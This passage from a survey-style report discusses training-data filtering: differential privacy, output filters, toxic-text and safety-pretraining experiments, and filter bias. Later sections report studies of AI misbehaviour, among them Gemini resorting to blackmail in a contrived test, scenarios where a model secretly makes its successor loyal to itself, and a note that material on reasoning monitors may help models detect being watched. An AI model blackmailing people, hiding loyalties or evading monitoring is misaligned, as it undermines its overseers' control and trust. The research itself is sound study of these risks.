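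Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the model. A training method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible resulting models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less the result depends on whether the record was there. The term δ is a tiny allowance for failure. To achieve this, the training program works out a gradient gᵢ for each record in a batch of B records, shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, and adds random noise in proportion to C:

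θ ← θ − (η/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Differentially private training shortens each record's gradient so that an unusual record can't move the model's weights far, then adds noise to hide the remaining effect. Both steps also make the model learn less from the rest of the data. Google used this method with a privacy parameter of ε = 2 to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. Google found no sign of memorisation in its tests, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. A frontier developer that accepted a similar loss would give up most of the capability it sells.

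The limit also applies to each record separately, and in VaultGemma a record was a stretch of 1,024 tokens. With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a certain text was in the training data could become at most 45 per cent sure after any amount of study of the model. If the text appeared in two records, the factor would be e⁴, or about 55, and they could become 86 per cent sure. For the key that people copied 18 times, the guarantee would be worthless, so developers need to deduplicate the data before training with differential privacy.

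Output filters are cheap, quick to apply and easy to correct, so they are the only remedy discussed here that a developer could apply to a finished model within the GDPR's one-month deadline. But they make crude mistakes. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer, which many people share, and OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Safeguards can also fail to block what they should, and Ahmed and colleagues extracted long passages from models whose developers already had safeguards against this.

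Retraining is the most expensive remedy, and the phone number example shows that even retraining may not stop a model from producing the data. For a closed service, it seems reasonable to honour removal requests when training the next model, as long as a filter blocks the requesters' data from outputs in the meantime.

### When preventing the output is enough

The evidence on removing hazardous knowledge does not apply well to personal data and copyrighted works. Virology is spread over thousands of papers, and removing it damages a model's knowledge of neighbouring sciences. But one person's address may be on only two web pages, and a model without it is no worse at anything. The difficulty is that developers may get erasure requests every day, whereas they remove virology once. Ghosal and colleagues designed their models for removing single sources, but developers would have to adopt such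 a design before training.

Exclusion should last much better for private facts than for published science. An attacker can restore the virology that a filter removed by downloading the papers and training the model on them, but can't do the same with a medical record that has since been taken off the web. Suppression lacks this advantage because it leaves the record in the weights.

Bogen and colleagues point to a precedent for accepting suppression all the same. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on requests that Google stop listing certain pages in searches for a person's name. The court required Google to remove the links from its European results and to take measures that would prevent or "at the very least, seriously discourage" Europeans from reaching them by other routes. Google did not have to delete the underlying data. The court accepted a barrier that a determined searcher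 might get past, because the harm came from strangers finding the page easily.

Many complaints about chatbots are of this kind. A man with a conviction from twenty years ago mostly wants the chatbot not to mention it to employers. A memorised novel hurts its author only when readers get the text from the chatbot instead of buying the book. For both people, a good filter on a closed model, which the developer tests and repairs, gives most of what retraining would, and sooner. Szpunar's emphasis on effective countermeasures lends some support to this approach.

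Suppressing a model's outputs is not enough for someone who never agreed to the training. A patient whose clinic sold their records can object to that use whatever the model outputs afterwards. Suppression is also not enough for material that is illegal to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse, which Bogen and colleagues say may need to be removed. Under the Munich rulings, the same applies to song lyrics, at least while the model is hosted on a German server.

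A developer that releases its weights can't rely on filters to protect any of these people. It has to deal with the man's conviction and the novelist's book before training, by deduplicating the data, leaving the text out, or buying a licence that covers copies in the weights.

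## Offensive text and text about misbehaving AI

Developers worry about some text because of how it might make a model behave, regardless of the facts it contains. A model trained on a racist forum may produce insults, and one trained on thousands of stories about scheming robots may act like those robots. Leaving out such text as a precaution is harder to justify than leaving out virology, because developers can change a model's behaviour after pretraining more easily than they can remove its knowledge.

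### Facts and tendencies

If no training document identifies the mutation that helps a virus spread through the air, someone usually has to supply that fact before a model can use it. But a model can learn rudeness from novels, film scripts and quoted arguments, so it doesn't depend on any particular document. Later training on polite or rude replies can reduce or increase it.

O'Brien and colleagues use this difference to explain why their biology filter gave lasting protection, while two other teams found that filtering out harmful text sometimes left models easier to attack, even after safety training. They suspect that a model may have to know what harmful behaviour looks like to avoid it. They expect this to hold for tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, but not for precise knowledge. They call this speculation, but when they attacked models from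 one of the other teams, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

Filtering out toxic text also does little to stop someone who wants a hateful chatbot. They can fine-tune an open-weight model on forum posts, which are free and take no expertise to find.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In the most direct test, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text the same and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five points.

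They then tried to make the models less toxic with a prompt asking for respectful language, with steering, and with DPO, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse replies. Steering finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic text from other text, and pushes the activity away from the toxic side as the model writes. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets. A higher loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

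| Treatment | Clean data only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Prompt | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| DPO | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean one, but it was less toxic after every treatment in the table. The score of 2.6 makes the result look slightly better than it is, because steering that strong did a lot of damage. In a fairer comparison, between settings that did about equal damage, the model with 4chan data scored 8.2 and the clean one 19.8. With steering, results improved as the share of 4chan text rose to 10 per cent, then got worse.

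Li and colleagues think the extra examples gave toxicity a more distinct place in the model's internal activity. If each concept i corresponds to a direction vᵢ of length one, they measure how entangled it is with the others by

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

A value near 1 means that another concept lies along almost the same line, so suppressing one also affects the other. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the team added examples of it. The evidence from the larger models is weaker. Simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on the most 4chan text than from that of the clean model, but only by about one percentage point on average.

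The experiment doesn't show that developers should seek out abusive text to train on, because C4 is unusually clean and an ordinary web crawl may already contain enough toxic text to have the same effect. The team also tested resistance to jailbreaks. With strong steering, 38.5 per cent of 200 attacks succeeded against the model trained on 4chan, compared with 46 per cent against the clean model. The difference is 15 prompts and could be due to chance.

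### Rewriting harmful text

Developers can also keep the subject matter of a harmful document without keeping the document itself. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of them. They taught every model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. To see whether the refusals lasted, they counted how often harmful requests succeeded after the fine-tuning.

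| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

The rewritten pages covered the same subjects and explained why they were sensitive. The refusal dialogues and moral lessons came from the most harmful pages. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model which has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it.

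The table gives firmer support to a narrower conclusion, that replacing harmful text works better than dropping it. The rise from 38.8 to 43.8 per cent is small next to the later improvements. Some of those improvements may have come from starting refusal training earlier, which a developer could do whether or not a model needs to understand harm.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, varied when the rewritten pages and refusals were introduced. Models were trained only on safe text at first, and the new material was added after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining, or never. Under ordinary text generation, the models that never got it were the least safe straight after pretraining, and those that got it from 20 or 60 per cent were the safest. A developer can therefore complete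 part of a training run before deciding whether to add this material, without making the model less safe.

Another option is to keep toxic text in the data but label it. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, added a note saying that such text was toxic. This reduced the probability of toxic output by up to 61 per cent and preserved accuracy on five standard language tasks. Maini's team extended this by scattering a warning tag through harmful passages. When the trained model writes, a search procedure drops continuations that seem likely to lead to the tag, which reduced the success rate of harmful requests to about 8 per cent.

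### Why medicine gave the opposite result

These findings seem to clash with the medical experiment, in which a model trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford argue that the tasks differ because a model that has never been trained on words such as "catheter" can learn to refuse whenever it meets unfamiliar vocabulary, whereas toxic remarks mostly use familiar words. A filter would not have removed any of the words in "Go back where you came from", so the model needs examples to learn to recognise the insult from its context.

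If a model without medical knowledge fails to refuse a question, it will produce nonsense about bone cysts, whereas a model that fails to be polite produces a real insult. Maini and colleagues measured how often their models complied, but not how useful the answers were, so a filter could make a model comply more often with requests for help building a bomb while making its help less useful. For hazardous knowledge, the loss of ability matters more than the rise in compliance, but abuse takes hardly any ability, so a filter has little to remove.

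### Whose text the filters removed

Early toxicity filters were often lists of forbidden words. Such a list blocks a support group's website that discusses an insult as well as text that uses the insult against someone. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) cites a 2021 finding by Dodge and colleagues that filtering C4 had reduced the use of words for groups that face discrimination.

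Image generators had a similar problem. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 model, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, filtering made the word "woman" 14 per cent less frequent in the data and the word "man" 6 per cent less frequent, probably because women appear more often in sexualised pictures. OpenAI largely corrected this by weighting the remaining pictures differently. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that, for the next version, the company loosened the broad filters and added specific ones for graphic sexual and hateful images.

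Stranisci and Hardmeier checked whether text filters still have this bias. They ran seven filters over web pages collected in August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. Among people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, it removed 3.0 per cent of mentions of women and 1.6 per cent of mentions of men. Perspective, a classifier from Google, removed little more than 0.1 per cent of mentions of any group.

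The bias against women is real but small compared with the imbalance already on the web. Women accounted for 21.5 per cent of the mentions before filtering, and the C4 word list would lower that to about 21.2 per cent. Much of the difference also came from pornography, since pornographic actors were the largest group of Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. But the study counted only people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database. It therefore provides little evidence about the older worry, which was how filters treat ordinary people who write about their own lives using words on the lists.

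### Stories about misbehaving AI

The web is full of fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their makers. A model that learns from these texts how an AI assistant behaves may behave that way itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training data contained different text about AI.

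One model was trained on unfiltered data. Another was trained on data filtered with a word list, which removed most discussion of AI and of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The filter removed 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining data. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1 per cent of extra documents, written by language models, about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's extra documents and well in the other's.

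The team then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The first set of scenarios came from articles and podcasts, and the extra documents covered similar situations. The second set came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents for it. The table shows how often the models chose the action their developers would not want.

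| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding stories about AI behaving well helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the stories alone. These stories often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, and the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing of the kind.

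The harm done by stories of bad behaviour is less clear. The extra stories only brought the model's score to about 50 per cent, which it would get by picking at random between the two options, and they made no difference on the textbook questions.

All the models were then fine-tuned in the same way, with safety examples included. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made bad choices 34 per cent of the time, while the model trained on good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour now did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier for later training to target, much as Li's team found with toxicity.

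When the good examples appeared only in an extra 1 per cent of training at the end, the model did just two percentage points worse after fine-tuning than one trained on them throughout. So a developer who regrets including the robot stories may not have to retrain the model from scratch. Adding the examples lowered average scores on seven general tests by two to four points.

These results come from one model per condition, and choosing between two written options is very different from running a company's computers. The good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly in general. The fine-tuning was simpler than at a leading developer, where further training might remove or strengthen the effect.

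Some writing about AI contains facts as well as portrayals. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A model trained on these discussions may more easily detect when someone is watching. As with virology papers, the risk comes mainly from the information in them. Few users need a model to know this information, so leaving it out makes the model only slightly less useful.

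### Deleting examples of a bad habit

In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to remove unwanted behaviour from a model by deleting the fine-tuning examples that showed it, and mostly failed. The result matters for the company's Gemini models because Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* found that most safety-related behaviour came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. Adding later stages, such as reinforcement learning, changed the test results very little.

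Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* closely examines two of Gemini's habits: doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test that gives it the chance. The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts. Both habits appeared when another Gemini model had written the answers, but mostly did not when other companies' models had written them.

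The team then picked out the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these with another model's removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail when the team replaced the answers to 540 role-play prompts or deleted those prompts. Using Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts, under 1 per cent of the total, was enough to make blackmail more common.

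The researchers don't know why deletion fails. The remaining answers may contain versions of the habit too mild for a filter to catch. The model may also infer from them what sort of assistant it is meant to be, and reproduce the habit as part of that role. If either explanation is right, habits differ from facts, which a model usually can't reconstruct from the style of its other training text. The work is informal and concerns fine-tuning, so it doesn't prove that pretraining filters fail in the same way, and Tice's filter did have some effect. In both experiments, though, adding examples of the desired behaviour changed the model more than deleting examples of the unwanted behaviour.

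### Propaganda and who draws up the list

People with very different views can agree that nerve-agent recipes are dangerous, but they disagree about which political texts are. Definitions of toxicity vary too. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that one popular word list mostly caught sexual terms and another mostly terms connected with race and women. Of the sentences that one classifier flagged as harmful, a second flagged only 35.8 per cent. Choosing one of these tools is an editorial decision, and outsiders often can't see it. The technical reports for ten of the model families in the survey, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any such filtering.

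Leaving propaganda out would probably also make a model worse at recognising it. A history teacher may ask why a wartime leaflet was persuasive, and a moderator may want to know whether a post repeats an old slander. In Li's experiment, models got steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan posts rose, and an earlier study by Longpre and colleagues found that filtering weakened this ability. Neither study tested propaganda, but like toxic text, it is hard to spot because the words are ordinary and only the context reveals what it is.

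Rewriting such text can remove historical evidence. One of Maini's examples rewrites a photograph's caption, which described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and explained that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version opens with a mother telling her child that this was a very painful part of history. The printed passage leaves out the place, the year and the souvenir trade. A historian would want those details, and the original caption was not hateful. Labelling a document with its source and date, instead of rewriting it, would keep such details.

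In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes that lawmakers ban training on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience, so that chatbots can't learn to exploit human weaknesses. The ban would cover research on loss aversion (people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain), herd behaviour and how the wording of a choice affects what people decide. Companies would document what they removed and disclose random samples of their data, and governments would pay hackers to find violations. Skladany would allow exceptions for some medical research and for educational tools kept apart from other systems.

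Manipulation can be too subtle for any output filter to catch, which is a good reason to look at training data. But Skladany's proposed ban treats the tendency to manipulate like a fact that a model won't learn if the research is left out. People sold things by stirring up fear of loss long before economists named it, and a model can learn how from advertisements, novels and sales letters. Skladany concedes that an AI might discover our weaknesses from the way we talk to one another, but replies that this is no reason to do nothing. Even so, the ban would take the research away from people who use it to defend themselves, such as a customer who asks a chatbot whether a "last chance" offer is a trick.

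Skladany argues that such removal is feasible because China has scrubbed discussion of Tiananmen Square from its internet. The example also shows how a government can use that power to suppress political discussion. Skladany says that "we should collectively decide" what chatbots see, but does not explain how people could challenge an entry on the list. The proposed board for pathogen data would at least give scientists deadlines and appeals.

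The suggestion that companies disclose samples of their data is worth keeping even without the ban. The reason for keeping a list of hazardous terms private doesn't apply to political subjects, so a developer that filters political text should publish its list of filtered terms and the share of documents it removed.
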